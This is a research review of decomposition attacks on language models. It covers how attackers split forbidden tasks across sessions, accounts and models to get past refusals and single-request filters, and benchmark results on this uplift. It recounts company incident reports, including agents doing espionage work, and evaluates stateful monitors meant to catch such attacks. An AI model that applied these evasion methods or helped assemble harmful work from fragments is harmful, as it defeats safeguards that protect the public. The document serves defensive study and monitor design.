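These figures are useful for comparing what a service might reveal, but they don't give a safe limit on the number of questions. The theorem requires the largest possible leak, while the estimators Kaneko and Baldwin used give lower bounds on it. If the true leak were 0.2 bits instead of 0.1, the attacker might need only 33 queries. The formula is also too general. A reply that settles a yes-or-no question leaks one bit and ends the attack after one query, but the formula requires almost seven. None of the three tests involved assembling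 forbidden knowledge from acceptable answers.

A leak is easier to measure when the secret comes from a short list. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) gave eight commercial models a secret number and told them to protect it. All eight refused to reveal it when asked directly. The researchers then trained a separate model to guess the number from the eight models' replies to ordinary, unrelated requests.

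A secret two-digit number chosen at random carries 6.64 bits of uncertainty. After Gemini 3.1 Pro's replies to the most revealing kind of request, 0.54 bits remained, so at least 6.1 bits had leaked. Claude Opus 4.6's replies revealed four-digit secrets in full 82% of the time. Replies to requests for lists of numbers leaked the most, while replies to open-ended requests leaked almost nothing.

The leak also depended heavily on the wording of the instruction to keep the secret. With Claude Opus 4.6, the guesser got 5% of digits right after a terse instruction and 64% after a long, emphatic one (a random guess would get 10%). An estimate for one deployment may therefore be badly wrong for another that runs the same model.

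Fairoze and colleagues could calculate this because they chose the secret and knew every value it could take. They did not test free-text secrets, and a developer has no comparable list of all the ways to describe a dangerous process. Their secrets were also in the model's context window, whereas the knowledge that a decomposed request draws on is usually in the model itself. The study still supports the basic premise of an inferential adversary, since a reviewer who read the replies would not have found the secret in them.

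*Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to addressing the problem of decomposed requests. It considers the probability that answers from k separate sessions combine into something forbidden, and compares the real model with an ideal one that has learned the patterns in its training data perfectly. The paper proves that the two models' probabilities differ by at most √(kΔ/2), where Δ is how much worse the real model is, on average, at predicting answers to the permitted questions. If Δ is 0.01, the difference is at most 0.16 for five sessions. For 200 sessions the limit is 1, which is uninformative because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1.

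The bound also doesn't determine how risky the ideal model would be, and nobody can run that model to find out. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that the probability of a forbidden result is hard to measure directly when very many texts would count as one. They use the probability of particular forbidden texts instead, which again gives only a lower limit on the risk. For their main tests on existing chat models, they asked four other models to judge which of two assembled answers would give an attacker more practical help. The resulting ranking of models can't be used to set ε, but it is relevant to how much an attacker gains by sending the pieces to a stronger model.

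## What attackers gain by combining models, and how well single-request filters detect it

An attacker who has split a task can send the pieces to different models. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) studies attackers who have access to a strong model that refuses harmful requests and a weak one that mostly doesn't. Many harmful tasks combine a hard but harmless part with an easy but harmful one. The attacker gives the hard part to the strong model and the easy part to the weak one, so neither model gets a request it would refuse.

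The weak model is typically one whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. An attacker can download them and remove the model's refusals with a modest amount of further training.

### Two models and four tasks

Jones and colleagues tried this on four kinds of task. A person worked out how to split the first two:

- **Vulnerable code.** The attacker wants a working program with a deliberate security flaw. The strong model writes a sound program, and the weak model adds the flaw.
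- **Explicit images.** The strong model draws an ordinary scene, and the weak model edits it.

Writing hacking scripts and manipulative tweets is harder to split into subtasks by hand, so the weak model proposed three harmless tasks that resembled the forbidden one. The strong model solved them, and the weak model then attempted the forbidden task with those solutions for reference. The tweets had to make particular users think less of a politician. No real users took part; GPT-4 predicted their reactions from the tweet histories of accounts in a Russian disinformation operation.

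| Task | Weak and strong model | Weak alone | Strong alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable code | Llama 2 70B, Claude 3 Opus | 3.3% | 0% | 42.7% |
| Explicit images | Stable Diffusion 1.5, DALL-E 3 | 6.0% | 0.3% | 32.7% |
| Hacking scripts | Mixtral 8x7B, Claude 3 Opus | 10.8% | 1.5% | 21.5% |
| Tweets aimed at one user | Mistral 7B, Claude 3 Opus | 68.0% | 0% | 71.7% |
| Tweets aimed at two users | Mistral 7B, Claude 3 Opus | 25.3% | 0% | 33.7% |

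The image figures are averages over three sets of 100 scenes. For a model alone, the table gives the better of two results, one from asking for the whole task at once and one from having the same model do every step of the split task. DALL-E 3 has only the first result because it could not edit images. On the tweets aimed at one user, Mistral 7B improved from 47.3% to 68.0% just by splitting the task and doing all the steps itself, and the further gain from adding Claude 3 Opus is small enough to be chance.

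The largest gain of any pairing was on the code tasks, where Mixtral 8x7B completed 25.3% alone and only 31.3% with Claude 3 Opus.

The strong models failed alone because they refused, and most of the weak ones because they weren't good enough. Llama 2 13B was an exception, refusing about 84% of the time even when it had a sound program to start from, and it succeeded in only 4% of cases when paired with Claude 3 Opus. The attack needs a weak model that complies and is reasonably competent. It generally succeeded more often when either model in the pair was more capable.

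### What the provider can see

In the code and image tasks, the company running the strong model received one request, for an ordinary program or picture. In the other two tasks, it received three harmless requests. Everything harmful happened on the attacker's machine. A monitor with the account's complete record would have had more data than a stateless filter, but nothing in that record was forbidden, and combining its contents would not have produced the forbidden result.

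A local model also gives the attacker more ways to split the task. Only the pieces sent to the guarded service have to be acceptable, whereas an attacker who relies on that service alone needs every piece to be acceptable.

Jones and colleagues conclude that even a perfectly aligned model can enable misuse without producing a harmful output. They want developers to test models in combination and to repeat the tests for as long as a model is in use, because an unchanged hosted model can become more useful to attackers when someone else releases a better downloadable one. It is less clear what a developer should do about a bad result, because the strong model in the code task wrote sound programs, which many of its customers pay for.

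The experiments have weaknesses. The researchers used Claude 3 Opus to write the programming and hacking tasks and GPT-4 to judge the results. They also made only weak attempts to jailbreak the strong models, and they acknowledge that on some tasks a better jailbreak might have worked more often than combining models.

### Measuring uplift

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, compared decomposition with jailbreaks on harder questions. They define a model's misuse rate as the share of harmful tasks that it completes correctly under a given attack, and uplift as

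misuse rate under attack − misuse rate of the weak model alone.

In the code task above, Claude 3 Opus succeeded more often when combined with Mistral 7B (49.7%) than with Llama 2 70B (42.7%). But Mistral 7B alone succeeded 24.3% of the time when asked directly, compared with 2.0% for Llama 2 70B. Adding Claude 3 Opus therefore raised the success rate by about 25 percentage points for an attacker with Mistral 7B and 41 for one with Llama 2 70B.

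Uplift can only show up on tasks that the weak model can't do, which is also why Sun and colleagues match their tasks to the attacker's own model. The strong model must refuse those tasks, or the attacker could just ask it directly. Brown and colleagues argue that existing tests failed to meet one or the other of these conditions. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of the questions in the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy without refusing.

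Brown and colleagues therefore made new questions, again multiple-choice, in four steps:

1. GPT-4.1 rewrote questions from the older test into more harmful ones, which gave 4,800 candidates.
2. Three strong models that were willing to answer gave their answers. The researchers kept the 4,042 questions on which all three agreed, and treated the shared answer as correct.
3. They kept the 1,227 questions that Claude Sonnet refused.
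4. They kept the questions that weak models got wrong in at least four of five runs, and removed some that were too similar.

This left 50 biology questions, about 1% of the candidates (or 0.7%, using the appendix's count of 7,500 candidates over three rounds). The researchers also produced 15 cybersecurity questions. Uplift on those was smaller, partly because the models refused fewer of them to begin with.

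### Decomposition against jailbreaks

Each attack could call the strong model up to 12 times per question. In the decomposition attack, a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, split each question and combined the answers. The table gives the misuse rate on the biology questions for the best of four jailbreaks and for the improved decomposition attack. All the models are from 2024 or 2025.

| Strong model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak | Decomposition |
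|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 70.7% | 74.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 65.6% |
| o3-mini | 77.7% | 86.1% | 81.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |

Decomposition did much better than jailbreaks against GPT-5 and somewhat better against o3. Against the other five models, the best jailbreak did about as well as decomposition or better. An attacker has little reason to split a question if the model is easy to jailbreak.

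GPT-5's uplift looks larger than it is because GPT-5 scored 1.3% only by having its refusals counted as wrong answers. Blind guessing among four options would score 25%, and the weak model scored between 28% and 33% when it split the questions and answered all the pieces itself. Measured against these baselines, GPT-5's uplift was between 17 and 26 points.

Guessing also affects the comparison with jailbreaks. In a decomposition attack, the weak model always picks an answer, whatever GPT-5 returns, while a refused jailbreak scores zero. If all the failed jailbreaks on GPT-5 were refusals, and the attacker had guessed after each one, the best jailbreak would have scored about 39%, cutting decomposition's lead from 32 points to 12. The same adjustment would erase nearly all of decomposition's lead on o3.

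Decomposition seems to help attackers by getting answers out of a model that would otherwise refuse, and not because having several answers to work from improves problem solving in general. Brown and colleagues checked this with questions from the older test, which the strong model answers anyway. Splitting those questions gave worse results than asking them directly, probably because something gets lost when a weak model divides a question and reassembles the answers. On the refused questions, accuracy rose with the number of pieces.

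GPT-5 answered only 48.3% of the fragments, so more than half didn't meet the condition that each fragment should be acceptable on its own. A more skilful attacker might have done better. The result shows that refusal training still has some effect on badly chosen fragments.

Partial refusals may hinder an attacker less than outright refusals do. Liao and colleagues used one model, with its refusals removed, to split 600 harmful goals into five questions each and to combine the answers. They varied only the model that answered the questions. GPT-5.2 refused 1.8% of the questions outright and partly refused another 19.2%, but its combined answers were still competitive with those of the other models. DeepSeek's chat model refused 11.1% outright, and its combined answers were less useful. Within two families of downloadable models, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, answers from larger models tended to help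 the attacker more. The study compared answers in pairs, so its results don't show how often any of the answers would have worked.

### Picking out a fragment

Brown and colleagues also tested whether a filter, Llama Guard 3, could recognise the attack from a single prompt. They gave it fragments of their harmful questions, mixed with fragments of questions that models normally answer. They did the same with jailbreak prompts.

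The results are given as AUC, short for "area under the curve". AUC is the probability that the filter scores a randomly chosen harmful prompt higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A filter that guesses has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has 1.

| Filter | Fragments | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 as released | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| After training on examples of the attack | 0.76 | 0.89 |

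Training improved the filter's recognition of both jailbreaks and fragments, but the trained filter was only slightly better at recognising fragments than the original had been at recognising jailbreaks. The test favoured the defender because the training examples came from the same attack, run by the same small model, as the test prompts. But the harmless fragments also came from a test of hazardous knowledge, which made the task harder because they resembled the harmful ones more closely than most ordinary requests would.

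A two-dimensional map of Llama 3 8B's activations as it read the prompts shows the jailbreaks close to the refused questions, and most fragments among the questions that models answer. This gives some support to the idea that filters reading activations have the same difficulty as filters reading text, but the evidence is weak because the map has only two dimensions and covers one small model.

Newer filters have not obviously done better. *Hidden in Plain Sight*, a 2026 benchmark of harmful tasks for AI agents, tested three recent filters on 1,522 subtasks without including what the subtasks were for. The filters labelled between 96.5% and 97.3% of them harmless. A person who checked 150 of the subtasks agreed with at least 94% of each filter's labels, so the filters were mostly right about the individual subtasks. If a filter has a 3% chance of flagging each subtask independently, a task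 with six subtasks has an 83% chance of raising no flags.

### When fragments are rare

Even a much better filter would have trouble, because fragments are probably a tiny share of all requests. Suppose that one request in 10,000 is a fragment, and that a filter catches 80% of fragments and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary requests. Out of a million requests, it would flag 80 of the 100 fragments and 9,999 of the 999,900 ordinary requests. Only about 0.8% of its 10,079 flags would be right.

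A reviewer spending five minutes on each flag would need about 840 hours to check them all, or more than ten hours for each fragment found. For half of the flags to be right, the filter would have to wrongly flag no more than about one in 12,500 ordinary requests.

The filters that Brown and colleagues tested were far less accurate than this. If the scores of harmful and harmless prompts follow two bell curves of equal width, a filter with an AUC of 0.76 that flags 1% of harmless prompts catches only about 9% of fragments. To catch 80%, it would have to flag about 44% of harmless prompts. Brown and colleagues report similar figures. When one prompt in 100 was harmful and they set the filter to catch 90% of those, only 1.5% of its flags were correct, which means it flagged about 60% of harmless prompts. When one in 1,000 was harmful, 0.3% of its flags were correct.

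A second, slower filter could check the flags before a person does, as in OpenAI's system for biology and cybersecurity. If it removed 99% of the false alarms in the example and kept all 80 fragments, 44% of the remaining flags would be correct. But it could do this only if the text contained a clue that the first filter missed, and a well-chosen fragment may contain none.

A flag that is usually wrong is a poor reason to block a user, but it may still be useful as one signal among several. Brown and colleagues use it this way in a monitor that stores each user's most suspicious prompts.

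### How far to trust the figures

With 50 questions, each one is worth two points, and the choice of questions alone could add a standard error of up to about seven points. The reported errors of two or three points seem to cover only the variation between runs. GPT-5's lead under decomposition is probably too large to be explained by the choice of questions, but the smaller differences in the table could be.

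Agreement between three models is also a weak substitute for checking the answers. The models may share a misconception, and one of them, GPT-4.1, wrote the questions. An attacker model with the same misconception would get credit for a wrong answer. Like the older multiple-choice test, this one is better for comparing attacks than for estimating harm.

The researchers kept questions that Claude Sonnet refused, which partly explains the Claude models' low scores under direct questioning. They also kept questions that weak models had got wrong. Some of those wrong answers were no doubt bad luck, so the weak model would tend to score a little better on a second attempt.

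### Newer models working as agents

*Hidden in Plain Sight* reports results for models from 2026 on tasks that an agent carries out with tools such as databases, code repositories and file storage. The researchers first gave each agent the whole harmful task. They then gave it the subtasks one at a time and cleared the conversation after each, so the agent could carry information forward only through the changes it had made in its working environment. The benchmark counts a split task as refused if the agent declined any subtask, and as completed only if every required change was in place at the end.

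| Model | Refused whole | Refused split | Completed whole | Completed split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (2025) | 92.9% | 9.1% | 0% | 64.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (2025) | 90.4% | 6.2% | 0% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) | 93.7% | 16.6% | 0% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 (2026) | 96.4% | 14.6% | 0% | 42.7% |
| GLM-5.3 (2026, downloadable) | 89.7% | 5.5% | 2.8% | 53.0% |

The gap between whole and split tasks is much wider than in the biology test, partly because the researchers designed these tasks to split cleanly.

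GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 refused more split tasks than the 2025 models did and completed fewer, but their safeguards don't account for most of that difference. GPT-5.6 Sol did not refuse in 68% of the split tasks it failed to complete, and Claude Opus 5 did not refuse in 74% of its failures. In those cases the agents made mistakes, which the researchers attribute to overthinking. A later model that made fewer mistakes and refused no more often would complete more of these tasks for an attacker.

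### As downloadable models improve

A better downloadable model affects uplift in two opposite ways. It is better at splitting tasks and combining answers, so the attacker gets more out of the guarded model. But it can also do more of the task alone, which leaves less for the guarded model to add. Once it can do the whole task, the uplift is zero, and a filter on the guarded model makes no difference to the attacker.

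Brown and colleagues found signs of this when they repeated the biology test with larger downloadable models from 2024 and 2025. Qwen2.5 72B scored 68% alone and 78% with help from GPT-5. Qwen3 235B scored 73% both alone and with GPT-5, but gained 12 points with Gemini 2.5. Llama 3.1 405B gained 37 points with GPT-5, but it had scored only 34% alone, partly because it refused some questions. An attacker who removed those refusals would probably have needed GPT-5 less. The researchers tuned these attacks less, so the true uplift may be somewhat higher.

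The attacker with Qwen3 235B got 73% of the questions right and gained nothing from GPT-5, while the attacker with the small Qwen2.5 7B got 51% right after gaining perhaps 20 points from GPT-5. A low uplift figure can therefore mean either that a developer's safeguards work well or that attackers no longer need the developer's model.

The agent benchmark raises the same question. Its control was a version of Llama 3.1 8B with its refusals removed, working on the whole tasks. That model refused none of the tasks but didn't complete any either, so by that baseline every split task the hosted models completed counts as uplift. But Llama 3.1 8B is a small model from 2024, and an attacker in 2026 could download GLM-5.3, which completed at least as many split tasks as GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5. The fairest baseline would be GLM-5.3 with its refusals removed, working on the whole tasks, but the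 benchmark has no figure for that.

A guarded model keeps its advantage until downloadable models catch up. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put the average lag on its general index at four months for January to May 2026. The lag can look shorter on public tests. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on tests whose questions developers cannot access.

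Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates that open-weight models lag the frontier in cybersecurity by six to seven months as of October 2026, with GLM-5.3 as the best downloadable model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

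If the lag stays about this long, a downloadable model will be able to do within a year much of what only guarded models can do today. By then, the guarded models will have improved too and will offer uplift on new tasks. So a filter on a hosted model mostly delays the misuse of any particular ability. The delay is useful, and AISI describes it as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can act before the same abilities become available without safeguards.

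A guarded model can also help an attacker when it is no better than the attacker's own. Brown and colleagues point out that the company hosting it may run it a hundred times faster than the attacker could, or may have connected it to tools and private data that the attacker lacks. Attackers can also use its harmless answers to train an open model. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) found that, in tests with models from 2024, such training closed about 40% of the gap in harmful capability between the open model and an unrestricted frontier model.

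## Cases reported by the companies that run the models

Most of the attacks described so far took place in experiments. Anthropic and OpenAI also publish reports about people they have caught misusing their models, some of whom had split up their work. These cases are messier than the experiments because few of them clearly meet all three conditions for a decomposed request, and many of the attackers also lied about who they were.

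### The espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to target about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a few of them.

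The attackers had built software that divided each intrusion into technical tasks, such as scanning for weak points or checking whether a login worked, and gave the tasks to separate Claude sub-agents. Each task looked legitimate on its own. The software kept track of the attack and combined results from many sessions. They also claimed to work for cybersecurity firms and to be testing defences. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

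The attack combined decomposition with a cover story, which makes it partly a jailbreak. Anthropic calls it a jailbreak in a shorter summary. Some of the tasks were also suspicious on their own. In one database theft, Claude extracted password data and created a hidden account for later access. Claude also kept notes on stolen logins and the attack's progress, so at least some sessions probably contained evidence of the larger operation. A better filter on single sessions might have caught part of it, and Anthropic improved its cyber classifiers afterwards.

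According to Anthropic, the "sustained nature of the attack" eventually triggered detection. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) write in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* that the company identified the misuse by joining evidence from separate sessions. This is plausible, because investigators spent the next ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as they found them, but Anthropic doesn't explain what set off the first alert. The pace may have helped, since the operation sent thousands of requests at its peak, often several per second, and a monitor could detect that without analyzing their content.

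Anthropic doesn't give the number of accounts, and it gives no start date, so we can't tell how long the operation went unnoticed. The report also lists no technical indicators, such as network addresses, that other defenders could look for in their own logs. Some security researchers criticised Anthropic for this because they couldn't check its claims. Anthropic's 2026 report includes such indicators for many of its cases.

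### Job applications and malware parts

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes a scheme to get remote jobs at Western companies under false identities. The scheme resembled others that raise money for North Korea, though OpenAI could not determine where the operators were. They used various accounts to write résumés, cover letters, fictional references and interview answers. They also wrote posts to recruit real people who would receive company laptops. Once apparently hired, the operators used ChatGPT to do the work and to invent excuses for avoiding video calls.

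Many honest applicants want help with a cover letter, so that part of the fraud matches an ordinary benign request. The excuses are harder to explain innocently. In their 2025 benchmark paper, Brown and colleagues treat the fraud as a decomposed task and argue that OpenAI needed to reason over many users' requests to stop it. OpenAI didn't explain how it found the accounts, but it noted that their behaviour matched patterns reported by Microsoft and Google. By the time it banned dozens of them, some of the applicants already seemed to have jobs.

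OpenAI's June follow-up, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), distinguishes core operators, who automated the résumés and recruited helpers, from likely contractors, who filled in the applications. The work was therefore probably split between people as well as accounts. OpenAI points out that using AI at every step also exposed the operators, because investigators could see the whole process.

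A malware case from October 2025 fits the definition of a decomposed request more closely. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a Russian-speaking operator who used several ChatGPT accounts to develop tools for stealing passwords. The model refused direct requests for malicious code, so the operator asked for building blocks, worked on the same code in different conversations, and probably assembled the pieces elsewhere. OpenAI also saw evidence of the activity in a criminal group's Telegram channel. It found no sign that its models had provided anything the operator couldn't have obtained from public sources, so although splitting the task got around the refusals, it may have saved the operator little more than time.

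### The Las Vegas explosion

In January 2025 an attacker blew up a vehicle outside a hotel in Las Vegas. One person died and seven were injured. According to Associated Press and Reuters reports quoted by Brown and colleagues, the attacker had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. A sport shooter might ask the first two questions, and anyone planning a party the third.

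The queries became public only after the explosion. They don't show whether the attacker was trying to get past a filter, or whether the questions came in one conversation or several. People planning something often ask small questions simply because they don't know those details. A search engine could probably have answered all three, so refusing them might have changed nothing. Even a monitor that saw all three together would have seen questions that many gun owners could ask.

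### Cases from 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a more deliberate case. A cell in northern Yemen used Claude Code to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Its members hid what the software was for and divided the work so that no single session revealed their full intent. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of their requests but not all. The cell test-fired a rocket, and when the test apparently failed, its members asked Claude within hours what had gone wrong. By the time Anthropic banned the accounts, the cell had built simulation tools that worked without Claude.

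In another case, a buyer in Russia looked for goods with both military and civilian uses through intermediaries in China and Hong Kong. The buyer's requests to Claude concerned price quotes, tender documents and suppliers, which Anthropic calls "individually mundane". But the buyer also used Claude to write briefings that openly described the purchases as a way to evade European trade controls. A filter might have caught the purpose from one of these briefings, without seeing the rest of the account.

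Sometimes even the full set of conversations contains little evidence of harm. A China-based studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 characters on dating apps it advertised as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, at least 25,000 people talked to these characters. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary role-play app, and no exchange showed the deception or the payments. Models from other companies suggested replies for the studio's human workers and made the profile pictures, so each company had only part of the record. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) warns that attackers may use different models at different stages of their work.

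People often use many accounts simply to get around usage limits and bans. One person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake political news. Operators whom Anthropic links to the Chinese company Alibaba used more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers as training data, peaking at nearly three million exchanges a day. When Anthropic banned one pool of accounts, the traffic quickly moved to another. Google also published a report on this kind of copying in 2026.

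An account's record can also mix requests from different people. A French-speaking activist ran a hacking campaign for a month on API keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, so the customers' records contained the attacker's requests as well as their own. A monitor that assessed each account as a whole might have flagged the customers as the attackers.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two clusters of accounts, both probably from China, that wrote comments and made images for fake users of the social network X. Some of the comments complained that data centres were raising electricity bills, which many real Americans also believe. The comments were deceptive because of who posted them, which OpenAI could establish partly by matching its models' output to posts on X. Most of the posts attracted little or no attention.

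### Searching the records afterwards

An investigation can start from a single alert. In May 2026, Anthropic's biology filter blocked a request for help with a grant application that proposed making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic looked further and found a platform that served dozens of researchers in countries where the company doesn't offer its models. Another investigation began with a tip from OpenAI about a user it had dealt with before, and led Anthropic to a political campaign in Kenya that posed as grassroots opinion.

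If no conversation raises an alert and nobody sends a tip, the company has to look for patterns in its records. Anthropic's Clio, which Tamkin and colleagues described in 2024, summarises conversations and groups similar ones so that an analyst can look at the groups. If 40 new accounts each asked for help with the same unusual piece of software, any one summary would look like routine programming, but the group might deserve a closer look.

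This method works best when the requests are similar, as when someone runs thousands of dating profiles from one set of instructions. The pieces of a decomposed request may have little in common. In the job fraud, a cover letter and an advertisement for someone to receive a laptop would probably end up in different groups. An analyst would then need to find some other link between them, such as a shared account.

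Grouping all past conversations is also too slow to repeat for every new request. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues point out that the work grows with the square of the number of transcripts, so ten times as many transcripts take a hundred times as much work. Their own monitor instead updates its groups as requests arrive. A company can still regroup all the conversations periodically, because no user is waiting for the result.

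A filter has to judge the first request before the second arrives. An investigator a week later can read both, check public posts and ask other companies what they know. The investigator can also drop a mistaken suspicion before it affects the user, whereas a filter's mistake immediately denies someone an answer. But by the time the investigator looks, the attacker has the answers. Anthropic banned a consultant who had used Claude to build a phone surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards. The ban stopped the consultant's design work with Claude, but the finished system ran on local models and stayed in use.

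A late ban helps more when the attacker still needs the model. The Yemeni cell came back for help after its test failed, so losing access at that point probably set it back. But an attacker with only three short questions can finish long before a review begins.

Review also requires records, but the chikungunya platform had sent its requests through a service that didn't retain their content. After Anthropic banned the accounts, the operator regained access within days. A search may also turn up mostly harmless activity. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

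### What gets into a report

These reports show that people split harmful work across sessions, accounts and companies. They can't be used to estimate how often this happens, because they include only cases that a company detected and chose to publish. Anthropic chose its 2026 cases because they were notable or new, and acknowledges that they "aren't typical misuse".

Recall can't be calculated from larger collections of cases either, because the total number of accounts that misused the models is unknown. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. If 1,000 accounts had misused its models in this way, it caught 83% of them, and if 10,000 had, it caught about 8%. The false positive rate is also unknown, because the reports don't give the number of innocent accounts that the companies investigated or banned.

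The selection probably also makes attackers look more careless than they are. The Russian buyer wrote down the plan to evade trade controls, and the malware developer posted evidence on Telegram. Someone who kept the plan offline and used unconnected accounts would be less likely to appear in a report. So we shouldn't conclude from these cases that a company can usually find the attacker's purpose in its records.

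The companies also have their own interests. Anthropic uses the espionage case to argue that defenders need models like Claude, and the companies it accuses of copying answers are its competitors. The accounts may still be accurate, but outsiders can rarely check them against the original logs.

Uplift is even harder to establish. Anthropic tries to judge how much its models added to the speed, scale and depth of an operation. In one case, a researcher planned experiments on bird flu in mammals with two of Anthropic's weaker models, because the filters on stronger ones blocked such work. Anthropic judged the help to be limited and mainly clerical. In the espionage campaign, Claude sometimes invented results, including logins that didn't work, so the attackers had to check what it told them. But nobody ran the same operations with only a downloadable model, a comparison that Brown and colleagues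 could make in their benchmark.

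## Monitors that remember a conversation or an account

The investigators in these cases could read a whole account after the event. A monitor does part of that work while requests are still arriving, so the service has a chance to withhold the last piece. The simplest way to look beyond a single request is to read the whole conversation, and the next is to read everything from one account.

### Reading the whole conversation

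If an attacker asks for A, B and C in the same conversation, a filter that reads only the latest request sees each one separately. A sequential monitor reads A, then A and B, then all three, and checks each time whether the requests so far point to a harmful goal. It keeps no state between conversations, so it can't help if the attacker opens a new one for each request.

In *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors*, Yueh-Han, Joshi and colleagues (2025) built DecomposedHarm, a dataset of 4,634 tasks for AI agents, image generation and question answering, each with a version split into harmless-looking steps. The split tasks succeeded 87% of the time on average against GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The researchers then tested a kind of defence they call "surprisingly easy", in which a small, cheap model with a carefully written prompt checked the accumulated requests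 after each step. Its defence success rate was 93%. It did better than Llama Guard 4 and the reasoning model o3-mini, while cutting costs by 90% and delay by 50%. It also held up when the researchers mixed many random tasks into the attacks.

How easy detection looks depends on the test. DecomposedHarm marks the step at which the harmful goal becomes achievable and counts a flag at or before that step as correct. A monitor that flagged the first message of every harmful conversation would get full credit, so we also need to know how often it flags benign conversations and how closely those resemble the attacks.

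Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *One Turn Too Late*, retested the sequential monitor on benign conversations that share their technical vocabulary with harmful ones. Using GPT-5.2, the monitor missed 41% of the harmful conversations and blocked 35% of the benign ones. Using the much smaller Qwen3 4B, it blocked only 10% of the benign conversations but missed 83% of the harmful ones.

### Reading the answer before the user does

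Shen and colleagues argue that a monitor needs to read the model's answers as well as the requests. If two users ask the same questions, one may get general overviews while the other gets enough detail to act on. A monitor that reads only the questions has to treat both users alike.

The TurnGate monitor sits between the model and the user. It reads the conversation and the model's draft answer, then either releases the answer or replaces it with a refusal. It looks for the first answer that would give a capable person enough information to carry out a harmful goal. Ideally, it releases every answer before that one, so a curious user isn't cut off early.

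To train it, the researchers had an automated attacker pursue harmful goals in chemistry and cybersecurity, adapting its questions to the answers it got. After each answer, an evaluator checked whether the attacker had enough to achieve its goal. This produced 8,000 harmful conversations, each marked at the turn where the attacker had enough, and the researchers added 8,000 benign ones. They first trained Qwen3 4B to copy the correct decisions, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for blocking at the right turn and penalise it for blocking too early, too late or in a benign conversation.

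| Monitor | Reads answers | Harmful, missed | Harmful, blocked early | Harmful, blocked at the right turn | Benign, blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Yes | 99.8% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Sequential monitor, GPT-5.2 | No | 41.2% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 35.2% |
| Prompted monitor, GPT-5.2 | Yes | 78.7% | 7.3% | 13.9% | 17.4% |
| TurnGate, Qwen3 4B | Yes | 17.7% | 40.9% | 41.4% | 16.6% |

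TurnGate missed far fewer attacks than the others and blocked about as many benign conversations as the prompted GPT-5.2 monitor. The GPT-5.2 monitor also read the answers but missed 79% of the attacks, so much of TurnGate's advantage probably comes from its training. Reinforcement learning reduced the share of attacks that TurnGate missed from 37.9% to 17.7%, but raised the share of harmful conversations it blocked too early from 27.8% to 40.9%.

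The training carried over only partly to other subjects. A version trained on chemistry missed 50% of the cybersecurity attacks, while one trained on cybersecurity missed 21%. When Shen and colleagues let the automated attacker try again after each block, it succeeded on 26% of goals within one round of five attempts and on nearly 68% within five rounds. The other defences did worse. Still, a monitor that keeps no record of earlier blocks gives a persistent attacker many chances, which is one reason to track the whole account.

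### Does more history help by itself?

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, compared monitors that read different amounts of the same conversations. They took the agent tasks from DecomposedHarm, 582 harmful and 583 benign, and had the model Gemma 4 write the agent's side of each conversation, including made-up tool results. They also made a harder version of each harmful conversation, with unrelated benign requests mixed in.

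The table gives the results with Gemma 4 as the monitor and at most 10% of benign conversations flagged. The last column is the share of harmful conversations in which the first flag came between the agent's first harmful commitment and the step that achieved the goal. The recall and timing figures may come from different thresholds, because the researchers chose the best threshold for each.

| What the monitor reads | What it judges | AUC | Recall | First flag well timed |
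|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message | The agent's action | 0.904 | 78.4% | 33.4% |
| Everything so far | The tasks taken together | 0.960 | 95.6% | 16.6% |
| Everything so far | The agent's latest action | 0.952 | 94.3% | 43.3% |
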